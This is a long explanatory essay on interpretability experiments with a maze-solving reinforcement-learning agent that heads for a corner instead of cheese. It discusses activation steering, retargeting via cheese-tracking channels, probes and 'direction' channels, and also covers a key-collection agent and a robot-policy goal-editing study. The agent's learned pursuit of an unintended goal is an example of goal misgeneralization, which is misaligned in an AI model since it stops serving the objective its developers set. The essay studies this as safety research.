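A reader of the original work suggested a way to find where in the network perception ends and planning begins. Subtracting the cheese from the input image erases it from the picture. The subtraction should keep working in later layers as long as the network is mainly decoding the image. The reader argued that the agent must have started to plan its moves at the layer where the subtraction stops working.

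Turner's experience doesn't fit well with the proposal that subtraction hides the cheese. Asked about the choice of layer, he recalled that only the layer they used gave good results, and he thought that the cheese direction "doesn't really work at other layers", though he hadn't checked recently. Under this proposal, subtraction should work at least as well in earlier layers, where the mouse and the cheese each affect a smaller area and overlap less, and it should almost certainly work very close to the input.

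The network's shortcuts may partly explain why subtraction failed at many layers. In each residual block, the input takes two routes, one through two convolutions and one that skips them, and the block adds the results at the end. An edit between the two convolutions doesn't affect the route that skips them, so information about the cheese still gets through. The layer that Mini and colleagues used is at the end of a block, where the two routes have joined, but many of the layers where subtraction failed may have been inside a block. This doesn't explain a failure at the end of an earlier block, so it would be worth repeating the search and comparing subtraction with deletion at each layer.

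Even a careful search might not find where planning starts. The mouse's area and the cheese's area overlap more with every convolution, and the network's final layers combine information from the whole image. This mixing alone could make the subtraction inaccurate before the network has computed anything about a route.

The opposite mistake is also possible. The network could use the walls and the cheese to work out the best move from every square of the maze, and look up the mouse's square only at the end. Most people would call that planning. But the cheese would have the same effect on these layers wherever the mouse was, so subtraction would still match deletion well after planning had begun.

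Transfer between mazes is a better test for this kind of planning. A route depends on the walls, so a direction that contained route information from one maze should fail in a maze with a different layout, even if the cheese is in the same place. The direction from seed 0 worked in seed 795, which suggests that halfway through the network, information about the cheese is still mostly about its position rather than how to reach it. Repeating the test at later layers could show where that changes.

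### What the edit adds to removing the cheese

Subtracting the cheese direction has a very similar effect to removing the cheese from the maze. An experimenter could therefore run a similar test without access to the network, by removing the cheese and watching where the agent goes. In most mazes, the agent would head toward the top right, as it does with subtraction.

This is what the skill and mixed readings predict. But defenders of the goal reading could reply that an agent that wants cheese and sees none might sensibly go where cheese has always been. Subtraction is no better than deletion at ruling this out, because in both cases the agent behaves as though no cheese is in view.

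The edit shows that the cheese's influence on the agent's choice passes through this layer, in a form that an experimenter can remove without ruining the agent's ability to move through the maze. Deletion could not show this. But a cheese-seeker and a corner-seeker that grabs any cheese it notices would both need to carry information about the cheese somewhere, so finding it in this layer doesn't favor either interpretation.

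Addition is more useful here because no obvious change to the maze would have the same effect. It roughly doubles the cheese's contribution to the layer without changing the picture. If the 5 by 5 agent passed distant cheese because the signal was too faint by this point in the network, a stronger signal should have drawn it to the cheese more often, but it didn't. This counts against the simplest version of the idea that the agent has the goal of reaching the cheese but fails to detect it.

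The evidence isn't conclusive, since the 6 by 6 agent did respond to addition in one maze, and setting much larger values in a single channel that tracks the cheese can draw the 5 by 5 agent to a chosen spot. The agent might also detect distant cheese well enough halfway through the network, then lose or misuse the information in later layers. That would still be a failure of skill, but fixing it would require changing the layers that turn the cheese's position into a move.

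## Editing the location the agent heads for

Subtracting the cheese direction works only if the cheese is near where it was when the researchers measured the direction, so the layer halfway through the network seems to carry the cheese's position. If later layers use that position to choose a route, changing it should send the mouse somewhere else. Mini and colleagues tested this by changing a single activation out of 32,768. In many mazes, the mouse ignored the real cheese and walked to the spot they had picked. They call this retargeting the agent.

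### Channels that follow the cheese

Grietzer first looked through the channels that the cheese direction affects. One of them, channel 55, had positive numbers where the cheese was and negative numbers elsewhere. He set the whole channel to zero in dozens of mazes. This weakened the agent's pull toward the cheese slightly but reliably, and nothing else about its behavior seemed to change.

He and Turner then inspected all 128 channels with a tool that redrew the activations whenever they moved the cheese. In eleven channels, they saw a patch of activations move with it. Mini and colleagues call these the cheese-tracking channels and conclude that the network represents the cheese's position redundantly.

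Searching for goal channels by eye can miss some. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, examined a maze agent from the same collection of networks. In the first layer, they found channels that responded to walls, paths and corners. In the next block, several channels picked out the mouse, but none was active only at the cheese. Trim and Grayston suggest that the agent may have learned to ignore the cheese, or that the grid at that depth may be too coarse to show it.

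This doesn't necessarily conflict with the eleven channels. Trim and Grayston may have looked at a different layer or at an agent that relies less on the cheese. They also looked for activity that appeared only at the cheese, which is a stricter requirement than a patch of activity that moves with the cheese.

### Setting one activation to +5.5

Channel 55 normally has a value of about 0.6 at the cheese. Mini and colleagues chose a different position in the channel and set the activation there to +5.5 in every forward pass, roughly nine times the natural value. They chose +5.5 after trying several values in the maze with seed 0. The other ten cheese-tracking channels still encoded the position of the real cheese, so the edit had to outweigh them.

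The mouse often went to the part of the maze that matched the edited position. In seed 0, this worked reliably for targets in the top half of the maze and less well in the bottom half. In the online discussion of the work by Mini and colleagues, Turner, who had not run the statistics, guessed that editing one activation in each of about eleven channels could send the mouse to the top left corner of the largest mazes about 50% of the time and to the bottom right corner about 14% of the time.

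The researchers also replaced all of channel 55's values with +5.6 at the target and −0.2 everywhere else. The mouse went to the target about as readily as before, and the real cheese attracted it slightly less. The channel therefore seems to influence the route mainly through its positive peak rather than the detailed pattern of negative values around it.

Among the cheese-tracking channels, a large value in channel 88 has much the same effect as one in channel 55, but edits to channel 42 seem to work only in certain parts of the maze.

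### Measuring the pull

To compare edits, Mini and colleagues needed a score for how strongly the agent is drawn to each square. The probability of walking straight there is a poor choice, because it shrinks with every step and makes distant squares look unattractive even if the agent heads for them confidently. They used the geometric mean of the step probabilities instead, which they call the normalized path probability. If the shortest path has n steps and the agent takes them with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

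P = (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ)^(1/n)

Suppose a path has four steps with probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9. Their product is 0.324, so the mouse walks straight to the target about a third of the time. The score is the fourth root of 0.324, or about 0.75. If every step had the same probability, the score would equal that probability, however long the path was.

The score can differ from the agent's success rate. If the agent takes 19 steps of a 20-step path with probability 0.95 each but makes one crucial turn with probability 0.01, the score is still about 0.76. The score also penalizes pauses and backward steps, even if the agent would have recovered and arrived.

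The researchers removed the cheese so that it couldn't compete with the edit, and targeted every open square in turn. In 13 by 13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they set one activation to +1.0 in each of the eleven channels. Spreading the edit over more channels worked better than using a single large value, which fits their view that the network's information about the cheese is distributed.

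The agent was harder to retarget in larger mazes. The researchers had at first suspected the opposite, after seeing the edit work well in one large maze out of three.

The edits also worked less well for targets far from the path between the mouse's starting square and the top-right corner. In the first 100 mazes, using seven of the eleven channels, the average score fell from about 0.9 for targets on this path to below 0.3 for targets 25 steps away. The unedited agent is also unlikely to visit such distant squares, so Mini and colleagues divided the score with the edit by the score without it. The ratio stayed above 1 at every distance, so the edit helped even far from the path. Only large mazes have squares that far from the path, so some of the decline may be due to maze size.

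This decline helps show whether the agent passes distant cheese because it fails to detect it. The edit bypasses the first half of the network, which has to find the cheese in the image, and puts a very strong signal into the middle. If poor detection in the early layers were the only problem, the edit should work about equally well everywhere. Since it doesn't, at least part of the weakness must arise in later layers, which may give distant targets less weight or be bad at working out routes to them.

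Moving the real cheese to a square attracted the agent more strongly than any of the edits did. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other cheese-seeking mechanisms that they didn't find. They are probably right, but some of the difference may arise because the edits are crude. Real cheese produces a pattern over several neighboring positions in each channel, while the edit produces a single spike.

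### Resampling from other mazes

A spike of +5.5 shows that a channel can influence the route, but not what information the channel normally carries. To study what the channels normally carry, Mini and colleagues resampled all eleven, replacing their activations with those the network had computed for a different maze. The network produces these values by itself.

They reasoned that if the eleven channels carry only the cheese's position, replacing the channels' activations with those from another maze that has its cheese in the same place shouldn't change the agent's behavior, even if all the walls are different. If the cheese in the other maze is somewhere else, the agent should act as though its own cheese had moved there.

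They checked this at the decision squares of 200 mazes. The swap changed the agent's most likely action in 40% of cases when the source maze had its cheese elsewhere, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. These channels therefore mainly contribute the cheese's position to the decision, though 11% is too many for position to be all they contribute. Some of the changes in that 11% may come from mazes where the agent was almost evenly split between actions, so a small disturbance would be enough to change its choice.

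The natural comparison for the 40% would be how often the preferred action changes when the cheese itself moves to the new location. We shouldn't expect 100% in either case, because moving the cheese wouldn't always change the best first step. The new location might lie down the same branch, or the agent might have been going to the corner anyway.

The mouse treats a cheese position copied from a source maze much as it treats real cheese, and it tends to ignore either one when it is far from the top-right corner. When the source maze had its cheese near the top right, the mouse went to that location, but when the cheese was in the bottom right, the mouse usually went to the top right instead.

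In a second test, the researchers measured how much resampling changed the action probabilities in the first 30 mazes, averaged over every open square. As a control, they did the same with eleven other channels picked at random.

| Channels resampled | Source maze has cheese in the same place | Source maze has cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
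| Eleven other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The location of the cheese mattered for the cheese-tracking channels and made almost no difference for the others. But if the cheese-tracking channels carried only position, the 0.88% figure should have been close to zero, and it is higher than the control's 0.60%. Turner said the results were a bit weaker than he would have expected if the hypothesis were true.

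The team suspected that any disturbance to the channels they had picked would have an unusually large effect on the agent's actions. A comparison of two single channels fits this. Resampling channel 55 changed the probabilities by 0.18% with the cheese in the same place and 0.31% with it elsewhere, while resampling channel 52, which they chose at random, changed them by 0.06% in both cases.

The measure also barely registers a decisive change at a single junction, because it averages over squares and most squares in a maze are in corridors, where the agent has only one sensible way to go. A reader of the work by Mini and colleagues suggested computing where the mouse would spend its time in the long run under the original and altered probabilities, then comparing the two. A flipped junction would then have a large effect, because it would change everything that came after it. The decision-square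 test avoids the problem by measuring only the squares where the choice matters, which is probably why its contrast of 40% to 11% is so much sharper.

### A belief or a motivation

Mini and colleagues described channel 55 as part of the agent's "cheese-seeking motivation". In the online discussion, a commenter called CatGoddess asked why they didn't simply say it encodes the agent's belief about where the cheese is. CatGoddess argued that when someone moves the cheese, the agent's model of its location is what should obviously change.

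Whether the channel encodes a belief or a motivation matters for choosing between the goal and skill readings. The experiment changed the agent's goal if the channel encodes a motivation, but if it encodes a belief, the experiment gave the agent a false belief about where the cheese is and left its goal unchanged.

Grietzer replied that several channels, including 42 and 88, carry the cheese's position, and that each seems to start a computation that encourages cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions. He thought of each channel as a "perceptual gate" to its own piece of cheese-seeking. His view gets some support from the different effects of editing channels 42 and 55. If the eleven channels were copies of one belief, we might expect the rest of the network to use them all in the same way. But later layers could use copies of one belief for different purposes, so the difference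 may reflect those layers more than the copies.

Turner answered that changing the agent's belief about where the cheese is counts as changing its motivation. By "cheese-seeking motivation" he meant a part of the computation that attracts the agent to a location in the maze. When there is cheese, that location follows it. He added that any motivation must ultimately consist of simple operations that don't look motivational on their own, so someone who inspects them one at a time will always be tempted to ask where the real motivation is.

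CatGoddess accepted that motivation must reduce to simple parts and that changing an agent's belief about the cheese can redirect it, but objected that this wouldn't scale. If an agent is clever enough and makes complicated plans, nobody could reliably predict which change to its picture of the world would make it put the red balls in the blue basket, for example. Some other part of the agent might allow that kind of control, and CatGoddess would reserve the word "values" for that part. The classic example would be a utility function, which scores each outcome by how desirable it is, though agents trained by reinforcement learning might not have one. Turner agreed about scaling and said he was more interested in how learned motivations are built than in controlling advanced systems this way.

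The two sides agree on nearly all the facts, and their dispute is partly about how to use a word. But in the everyday sense of the terms, the channels look more like a belief. When the researchers write a distant position into them, the agent often ignores it, just as it ignores distant cheese. Something after this layer must therefore determine how much a position matters, and that is closer to what most people mean by wanting.

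*Exploring Shard-like Behavior*, a later study of the same agent, also found that the network can represent information without acting on it. The study used probes, simple classifiers trained to read a piece of information from activations, to detect whether a maze contained cheese. At most of the layers tested, the probes were perfectly accurate for every combination of mouse and cheese positions in a maze without inner walls. But the cheese affected the mouse's moves only when the two were fairly close together.

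That is further evidence that the agent can detect distant cheese. The evidence is limited because a maze without walls is an easy case, a probe can pick up information that the network never uses, and telling whether there is cheese is easier than telling where it is.

One could test whether channel 55 represents a belief or a motivation by comparing its peak at cheese the agent goes to with its peak at cheese the agent passes by. If the peaks are equally high, the channel encodes the cheese's position and the choice comes later in the network. A lower peak at the cheese the agent passes by would be harder to interpret, since it could mean that the cheese attracts the agent less or that the network detects it less well.

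Researchers have run into the same problem with language models. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that an agent in a grid world can miss its goal and still act sensibly given its mistaken picture of the grid. The study therefore trains probes to decode that picture from the model's activations, then checks whether the model's moves make sense on the decoded map.

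Retargeting gives the agent a false belief about where the cheese is and checks whether its moves fit that belief. An agent that wanted only cheese, believed the cheese was in the bottom right and knew how to get there would go there. The maze agent often doesn't, so either it has another goal that competes with the cheese or it lacks the skill to reach that part of the maze.

### A position and the skill of getting there

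After the subtraction, the mouse heads for the top right, where it might have gone out of habit. Retargeting sends it to places where it has never found cheese and would not normally go. The edited activation marks a position and contains nothing about walls, yet the mouse still follows winding corridors to reach it. Later layers must be combining the position with information about the maze from elsewhere in the network. The network seems to have a fairly general navigation skill that gets its destination from the cheese-tracking channels.

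When the signal in one channel was moved while the others still marked the real cheese, the mouse usually went either to the new target or to one of its usual destinations. Turner and his colleagues note that the network could have used the cheese as a clue to where the top right of the maze was, in which case the edit might have left the mouse unable to find its way.

This is hard to reconcile with the strict skill reading. It fits the goal reading better, but only for targets the agent will pursue. The mixed reading can explain both the successes and the failures, since a target far from the corner would compete with the agent's tendency to go there.

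Calling the skill "general" may also overstate it. The edits work best near the path to the corner, where the mouse can follow its usual route and needs only a short detour at the end. It could make many of these detours without planning, just by turning toward the target at each junction. A better test of planning would use targets that the mouse can reach only by first walking away from them. An average over all squares includes such targets but doesn't show how the mouse did on them.

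*Editing the Goal* (Perales Valdes and Garg, 2026) separates goal from skill more cleanly, using a simulated robot controlled by π0.5, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. In two of the study's scenes, the instruction told the robot which of two black bowls to put on a plate, the one on the stove or the one on a wooden cabinet. The instruction often has little effect on what the model does, and on one set of ten tasks the model succeeded in 61 of 100 runs without an instruction. The researchers therefore used only scenes in which it rarely succeeded without one, much as Mini and colleagues used only mazes with a decision square.

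Perales Valdes and Garg left the instruction's text alone and replaced the activations for its goal word, such as "stove", with those for the other instruction's goal word. When they did this at either of two early layers, the robot moved the other bowl in 10 out of 10 runs in both scenes. They also added a fixed difference between the two words' activations, which resembles the cheese direction. At double its natural size, this difference worked in 8 to 10 out of 10 runs, while random vectors of the same size never did.

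In a larger series, they edited only selected components of the goal word's activations. The best of these edits worked in 20 out of 20 runs, as often as giving the robot the other instruction. Of the runs that failed to complete the new task, 89% completed the original one, so edits that didn't change the robot's goal seldom damaged its skill. In the maze, by contrast, no edit drew the agent as strongly as moving the cheese did.

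The robot study also suggests why an edit might have too little effect. Perales Valdes and Garg could redirect the robot by replacing the activations for the goal word as late as layer 6 when the instructions differed in where the object was, but only up to layer 2 when the instructions differed in which object to pick up. When they also replaced the activations for the rest of the instruction and the camera images, they could still redirect the robot at layer 13. By that depth, information about the goal had evidently spread from the word to the activations for the images.

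Something similar may have happened in the maze network. By the halfway point, some of the other 117 channels may already carry some information about the cheese's position, in a form not recognizable by eye. The direction-signaling channels that *Localizing Goal Misgeneralization* describes near the end of the network may use that information as well as information from the eleven channels. Mini and colleagues could check by resampling larger and larger sets of channels from a maze with the cheese at the target, until the mouse went there as readily as it goes to real cheese.

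## Finding what pulls the agent toward the corner

When Mini and colleagues hide the cheese from the mouse, or write a faraway cheese position into the network, the mouse usually heads toward the top right corner anyway. Their edits to the cheese signal don't show why. The mouse might be aiming for the corner, or it might just favor moves up and right. Researchers have looked for the source of this pull in two layers. In the layer halfway through the network, a second activation direction strengthens the pull. In the last convolutional layer, individual channels indicate the mouse's next move.

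### The top-right direction

A member of the team told Turner that if adding and subtracting directions worked as well as he hoped, the maze network should have more than one direction that changed its behavior. He had already tried to find a second and failed. The idea that worked came from Grietzer's observation that the mouse is more likely to go to the top right when the last square it can reach there is closer to the corner itself.

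Turner took a maze and made a copy with an extra corridor leading to the extreme top-right corner. He ran the network on both, with the mouse on its starting square and the cheese in its usual place, and subtracted one set of activations from the other at the layer he had used for the cheese direction:

T = A(opened maze, start) − A(original maze, start)

He then added multiples of T at every step, as he had with the cheese direction.

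The formula in the paper by Mini and colleagues has the two mazes in the opposite order from their illustration and Turner's account, which both put the opened maze first. In Turner's experience, an open square in the corner produces a useful direction only if it is connected to the rest of the maze.

In a test on 100 mazes, adding T made the mouse more likely to step toward the corner at the decision square, but subtracting it had almost no effect.

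Adding T has the clearest effect in mazes where the agent normally stops short of the corner. In seed 0, the mouse usually settles well below the top right. With T added, it goes all the way there, although the real maze has no new corridor. The same happens in seeds 2 and 22. In these mazes, at least, the mouse could already find its way to the corner. It stopped early because the corner didn't attract it enough, or because something else attracted it more.

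The effect of adding T does not grow in proportion to the multiple used. In seed 0, half of T had a minor effect and the full T had a strong one, but five or ten times T added little more. At twenty times T, the mouse began to move down and left. T usually has less effect in small mazes, and in seed 1, a maze of only 3 by 3 squares, adding it changed nothing.

### A stronger priority or an imaginary path

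Mini and colleagues suggest that the network tracks the priority of going to the top-right corner, and that adding T raises this priority. If so, they have found part of a corner goal. A reader of Turner's post proposed instead that T changes what the network perceives. The two mazes differ in whether there is a path to the extreme corner, so adding T might make the network act as though there were one.

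The reader illustrated this with a deliberately simple agent that values a square by its coordinates, counted from the bottom left, and values cheese at 10 points:

value = x + y + 10 · [cheese found]

Suppose the cheese is at (8, 12), which makes it worth 30, and the best other square the mouse can reach is (18, 10), worth 28. The mouse goes for the cheese. If an edit makes the mouse believe it can reach (18, 18), worth 36, it will head for the corner. The edit changes which squares the mouse believes it can reach without changing how much it values them.

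This account also explains why subtracting T does so little. The original maze has no path to the extreme corner, so there is nothing to remove. For the cheese direction, subtraction has more effect than addition, which fits this account because the cheese is already in view. A second reader pointed out that if T acted on a general preference for the top right, subtracting it should weaken that preference whether or not there was a path.

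One could test this by subtracting T in the opened maze, where the path exists. On the starting square, the network's output has to match its output in the original maze, because the subtraction restores the original activations. If the mouse also behaved as it does in the original maze on every other square, that would support the perceptual account. Adding T in the opened maze should have little effect.

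The network's structure also makes a maze-wide priority unlikely at this depth. Each activation in the layer depends on only a patch of the image, so T must be zero wherever that patch doesn't include the new corridor. Adding T can therefore only add information about the area around the corridor. That information could be "there is a path here" or "this is a good place to go", and the network may not separate the two any more than it does for cheese.

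Turner's attempts to move T from one maze to another fit this. The direction from seed 0 worked in seed 2, and Mini and colleagues report that such transfers often succeed, though they don't say how often. In seed 28, the same direction made the mouse go up and then right without quite reaching the corner. When Turner added T from the tiny maze of seed 1 in a much larger maze, the mouse navigated competently to the middle.

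T seems to mark a place in the image, as the cheese direction does, rather than carry the instruction "go to the top-right corner". That would explain the last result. Procgen places small mazes in the center of the image, so the top right of a 3 by 3 maze is near the middle of the image, where the mouse went. If T does mark a place, it should transfer best between mazes of similar size.

Subtracting T barely changes the mouse's usual trips to the top right, so T probably doesn't cause them. Experimenters can use T to strengthen the pull toward the corner, but they still have no direction that removes it.

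### Using both directions at once

Turner and his colleagues also added T while subtracting the cheese direction. The mouse then ignored the cheese and went to the extreme top right, so each edit had its usual effect. This surprised them, because training had never included either edit, let alone both.

Turner describes the effects as roughly additive. If Δ(s, t) is the change in the action probabilities when an experimenter adds s times the cheese direction and t times T, additivity means that

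Δ(s, t) = Δ(s, 0) + Δ(0, t)

This can't hold everywhere, since probabilities can't go above 1. Where subtracting the cheese direction already makes the mouse almost certain to take the corner path, adding T can't raise that probability much. A reader suggested measuring Δ over a range of values for s and t to find where the equation fails. The paper illustrates the combination only for s = −1 and t = +1, in a single maze, and says the two directions "sometimes" don't interfere.

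This is weak evidence for the mixed reading, in which one pull toward cheese and another toward the corner are under separate control. If the cheese is far from the corner, the two directions change mostly different activations, so they have little chance to interfere at this layer. An agent with one complicated goal could also store the position of the cheese and the layout of the corner separately. A more demanding test would use mazes in which the cheese is close to the new corridor.

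### Channels that signal the next move

The top-right direction acts on a layer where the network is still processing what is in the maze. *Localizing Goal Misgeneralization in a Maze-Solving Policy Network* examines the last convolutional layer, whose output feeds the final layers that choose an action. The work was a final project in ARENA, a training program for AI safety researchers.

The author began with two mazes that differed by a single wall. The path to the cheese started with a step up in one maze and a step right in the other. Channel 121 was among the channels that differed most between the two mazes. The author then rotated the mazes and added up the channel's activations in each of the eight versions. The sum was above 35 in the two versions where the way to the cheese was up, and no higher than 10.4 in the other six.

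Summing the activations discards their positions in the grid. The author checked the positions and found only that high values occur near the mouse, as expected if the channel carries information about the mouse's next step.

The next test used 25 by 25 mazes with the mouse on the decision square. The author collected 1,000 cases with the cheese in the top-right 5 by 5 area, as in training, and 1,000 with the cheese elsewhere, keeping only cases where channel 121 had a sum above 30. Channel 73 appears to do for "right" what channel 121 does for "up", so the author tested it the same way. The results were so similar that the author checked three times for a mistake.

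| When the channel is high | 121 ("up"), cheese as in training | 121 ("up"), cheese elsewhere | 73 ("right"), cheese as in training | 73 ("right"), cheese elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese is that way | 99.5% | 39.1% | 98% | 33% |
| Corner is that way | 0.5% | 60.9% | 2% | 67% |
| Mouse's likeliest move is that way | 99.7% | 95.1% | 98% | 98% |

In the training-like mazes, a high value in channel 121 almost always means the cheese is up. In the other mazes, it more often than not means the corner is up. The mouse goes up in about 95% of cases in both kinds of maze, so in the other mazes it usually heads away from the cheese.

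However, the mouse follows channel 121 less reliably toward the cheese than toward the corner. In the mazes with cheese elsewhere, the mouse went up in 99% of the cases where the corner was up, but in only 89% of those where the cheese was up. Other parts of the network must sometimes override the channel, and they seem to do so mostly when it steers the mouse toward the cheese.

The contrast between the two kinds of maze may be somewhat exaggerated. The author notes that the decision square is closer to both the cheese and the corner in training-like mazes, and that the comparison doesn't control for this. It would also help to know how often the cheese is up across all decision squares, including those where the channel is low. The mouse starts at the bottom left, so the path to the top-right corner probably goes up more often than the path to randomly placed cheese. If the cheese were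 up at only 25% of all decision squares, for example, a figure of 39% would mean the channel still carried some information about the cheese.

### What a probe would call channel 121

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the agent keeps track of the cheese, and trains a probe on mazes like the ones the agent was trained on. The probe learns to predict "the cheese is up" when the value of channel 121 is high. At decision squares, it is right 99.5% of the time, so the researcher labels the channel "direction of the cheese".

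The researcher then watches the mouse in a new maze, where the cheese is down and the corner is up. Channel 121 is high and the mouse goes up. The label is correct in only 39% of such cases, but a researcher who trusted it would conclude that the agent wants the cheese and is mistaken about where it is. That would support the goal reading and explain the trip to the corner as a failure of perception. If the researcher had trained the probe only on mazes with the cheese far from the corner, they might have labeled the same channel "direction of the corner" and taken it as support for the skill reading.

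The channel's label has the same ambiguity it was supposed to resolve. Training didn't determine what the agent would pursue when the cheese was far from the corner, and mazes like those in training can't show what the channel tracks in that case. A more accurate probe wouldn't help, since this one is already nearly perfect on the mazes it was trained on.

The probe also has to be tested on mazes where the cheese is far from the corner, because that is where the agent's behavior changes. Training-like mazes in which the cheese and the corner merely lie in different directions aren't enough. The decision squares in the table already meet that condition, and the channel matched the direction of the cheese in nearly all of them.

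The problem is even clearer with the agent trained with cheese only in the corner square. In its training mazes, the path to the cheese is always the path to the corner, so any channel that signals the path to the corner would look like a cheese detector. Yet Turner found that this agent never detours for cheese.

Of the three descriptions in the table, only "the mouse will go up" holds in both kinds of maze. The final layers only have to turn the channel's value into a move, and "go up" is enough for that. The study suggests that they interpret a high value as "path to cheese is UP", which works in training and misleads the mouse elsewhere, but nothing in the table requires them to treat the signal as being about cheese.

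### Turning off the "up" channel

The table shows only that high values and upward moves occur together. To test whether the channel causes the moves, the author set all of channel 121 to zero and ran the agent through 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, so that going up would often take the agent the wrong way. These mazes were 15 by 15 squares, because in 25 by 25 mazes the agent hardly ever reaches cheese in that corner.

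| | Original agent found the cheese | Original agent missed the cheese |
|---|---|---|
| Found it with channel 121 at zero | 36.6% | 15.7% |
| Missed it with channel 121 at zero | 3.5% | 42.2% |

The success rate rose from 40% to 52%. The four figures add up to 98%, and the study doesn't explain the missing 2%. The agent picks its moves partly at random, so some mazes would change from failure to success even without an edit, but about as many would change the other way. Here the gains outnumber the losses by more than four to one, so channel 121 clearly pushes the mouse up.

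It is less clear that the edit helped the mouse pursue the cheese. The cheese may have been attracting the mouse all along, but less strongly than the push upward. The mouse would then have had the skill to reach the cheese in many of the mazes where it failed, which would favor the mixed reading over a simple failure of ability. But a mouse that is less inclined to go up is also more likely to wander along the bottom of the maze, and the cheese was at the end of it, so the mouse could have found the cheese without being attracted to it.

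Running the same edit without cheese would help distinguish these explanations. If the mouse reached the bottom-right corner just as often, the improvement would depend little on cheese.

Even with channel 121 set to zero, the agent missed the cheese in about 46% of the mazes, so the pull toward the corner probably doesn't depend on this channel alone. The author lists ten channels that seem to favor particular directions, including another for "up", but checked only 121 and 73 on random mazes. Setting 16 important channels to zero in one of the original mazes changed the policy a lot, but the agent would still have gone to the cheese. That test is hard to interpret because some of these channels never come near zero in normal use.

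### A destination, a routine or several pulls

In the 2,000 cases at decision squares, channel 121 was high only when the way up led to the cheese or the corner. If the agent simply preferred to go up whenever it could, the channel should sometimes also have been high when up led to a dead end or back toward the start. Such a simple preference is therefore unlikely, and the network seems to take account of where a path goes before it signals a move.

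A network could still pass this test without representing the corner as a place to reach. Every square with two even coordinates is open and every square with two odd coordinates is a wall, so the network could learn shortcuts for recognizing the main route through such regular mazes. The author wonders whether a clear "go up" channel would exist at all in less regular ones. Even if the corner is the agent's destination, the agent doesn't reach it reliably, since in seed 0 the mouse settles well short of it until an experimenter adds T.

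The author's hypothesis is close to the mixed reading. Under this hypothesis, many components in the network each contribute toward an action, some in response to the path to the cheese and others to the path to the corner. The final layers add up these contributions, and the agent takes the action with the largest total. The farther the cheese is from the corner, the less often channel 121 indicates the path to it, which matches the effect of distance on the agent's choices. The author guesses that the agent first learned to go to the corner and only later to go to the cheese, and that training stopped once it was collecting all the reward, before the older goal had disappeared.

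That history is plausible, but the channel activations can't be used to confirm it. By the last convolutional layer, the network may already have mostly decided between cheese and corner, and a channel that signals the decision would look the same whether two goals had competed or one complicated goal had ranked the options. The activations are still evidence against the agent having only a corner goal or only a cheese goal. An agent that sought only the corner would have no reason to raise channel 121 for the cheese in training-like mazes, and an agent that wanted only cheese and could detect it would have no reason to raise the channel for the corner elsewhere.

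The next step would be to find out what drives channel 121. With existing tools, an experimenter could subtract the cheese direction halfway through the network, at a decision square where the channel is high because the cheese is up, and observe the last layer. If channel 121 fell and channel 73 rose because the corner was to the right, the push toward the corner would either have been present all along or have appeared as soon as the cheese signal was gone. Varying the amount subtracted could help distinguish these possibilities. A steady rise in channel 73 as the cheese signal weakened would look like two competing pulls, while a sudden switch would suggest that the network turns to the corner only when it no longer detects any cheese.

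## Paired tests in other agents: key collection, box pushing and language models

The cheese agent chooses between an object and a place, so when an edit sends the mouse to the corner, it is hard to tell whether the edit removed a goal or kept the mouse from detecting the cheese. An agent that chooses among several objects allows a clearer test. If an edit changes only its goal, the agent should go to a different object and find its way there as well as before.

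A master's student at the University of Cape Town ran such a test on Heist, another maze game from Procgen. The player collects up to three keys in a fixed order (blue, green, red) to open the matching locks and reach a gem. The student's network had 5 convolutional layers, compared with 15 in the cheese agent's, and learned to play almost perfectly.

### Changing which key the agent takes

The student built a cross-shaped maze without locks and put one item in each of its four arms. The agent could have gone straight to the gem, but in 93% of trials it took the blue key first. Training had required that order, and the agent kept to it when the keys no longer opened anything.

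The student then added the same number to every activation in one layer. With +4.8 in a late convolutional layer, the agent took the green key first in 94% of trials, and with −5.8 it took the red key first in 52%. At the most extreme offsets it more often collected nothing, but it generally still navigated to the items. Directions computed for particular items, like the cheese direction, were far less effective.

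Surprisingly, a single number can pick out the green key. The student found that the same channels respond to all four items, but at different levels. As the agent approached each item at the end of the same corridor, a channel's average activation followed nearly the same curve, shifted up or down depending on the item. Activations were also strongly negative in the parts of the maze that the agent still had to visit, and they rose toward zero when it collected the item there. In one channel, the average rose from −12.6 at the start of an episode to −0.8 near the end. Adding a positive number therefore makes the activations look like those from later in the game, when the blue key is gone and the green one is next.

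If that explanation is right, the edit may not have changed the agent's goal. The agent might still be working through its usual sequence, with a false belief about how far along it is. Retargeting the cheese agent raises the same ambiguity, because that edit could have changed either a motivation or a belief about where the cheese was.

The explanation also doesn't account for why a negative offset should lead to the red key, as the student acknowledges. In an earlier layer, an offset of +0.3 made the agent take the red key first in 75% of trials, and in the first layer the best offset sent it to the gem in 50%. It is hard to predict which offset will lead to which target.

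### Places rather than objects

In another experiment, the student set the activations to zero in three arms of the cross and left the fourth alone. The walls didn't change, so the agent could still walk anywhere, but it went to the untouched arm in 100% of trials. Zero is within the normal range for these activations, so this is better evidence of how the network normally works than an edit that doesn't resemble any natural state.

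The student describes the negative values as suppressing future targets until their turn comes. That description does not fit the result well, since removing the suppression should have made the three arms more attractive. The student's other description, that negative values mark regions worth visiting, fits better, because setting them to zero removes the mark and leaves nothing to direct the agent there.

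The student shuffled the items among the arms to test whether the marks belong to objects or to places. The agent avoided the edited arms whichever items they held, so the edit acts on locations, as subtracting the cheese direction does. Editing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to make the agent avoid those arms every time, and leaving out one of the 13 could lower the success rate by up to 25%. The edit shows how the network steers away from an arm but not why it prefers blue keys to green ones.

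The offset experiment needs the same control. The items' positions varied within each arm, but unless the keys also changed arms, the offset might have favored one arm of the cross rather than one color of key.

The student also trained probes to read from each layer which item the agent should collect next and which way it would move.

| Layer | Next item | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional 1a | 20.0% | 25.1% |
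| Convolutional 2a | 96.6% | 42.7% |
| Convolutional 3a | 99.3% | 63.6% |
| Convolutional 4a | 97.6% | 51.7% |
| Fully connected 1 | 87.5% | 62.9% |
| Fully connected 2 | 76.8% | 67.3% |
| Fully connected 3 | 20.4% | 21.1% |

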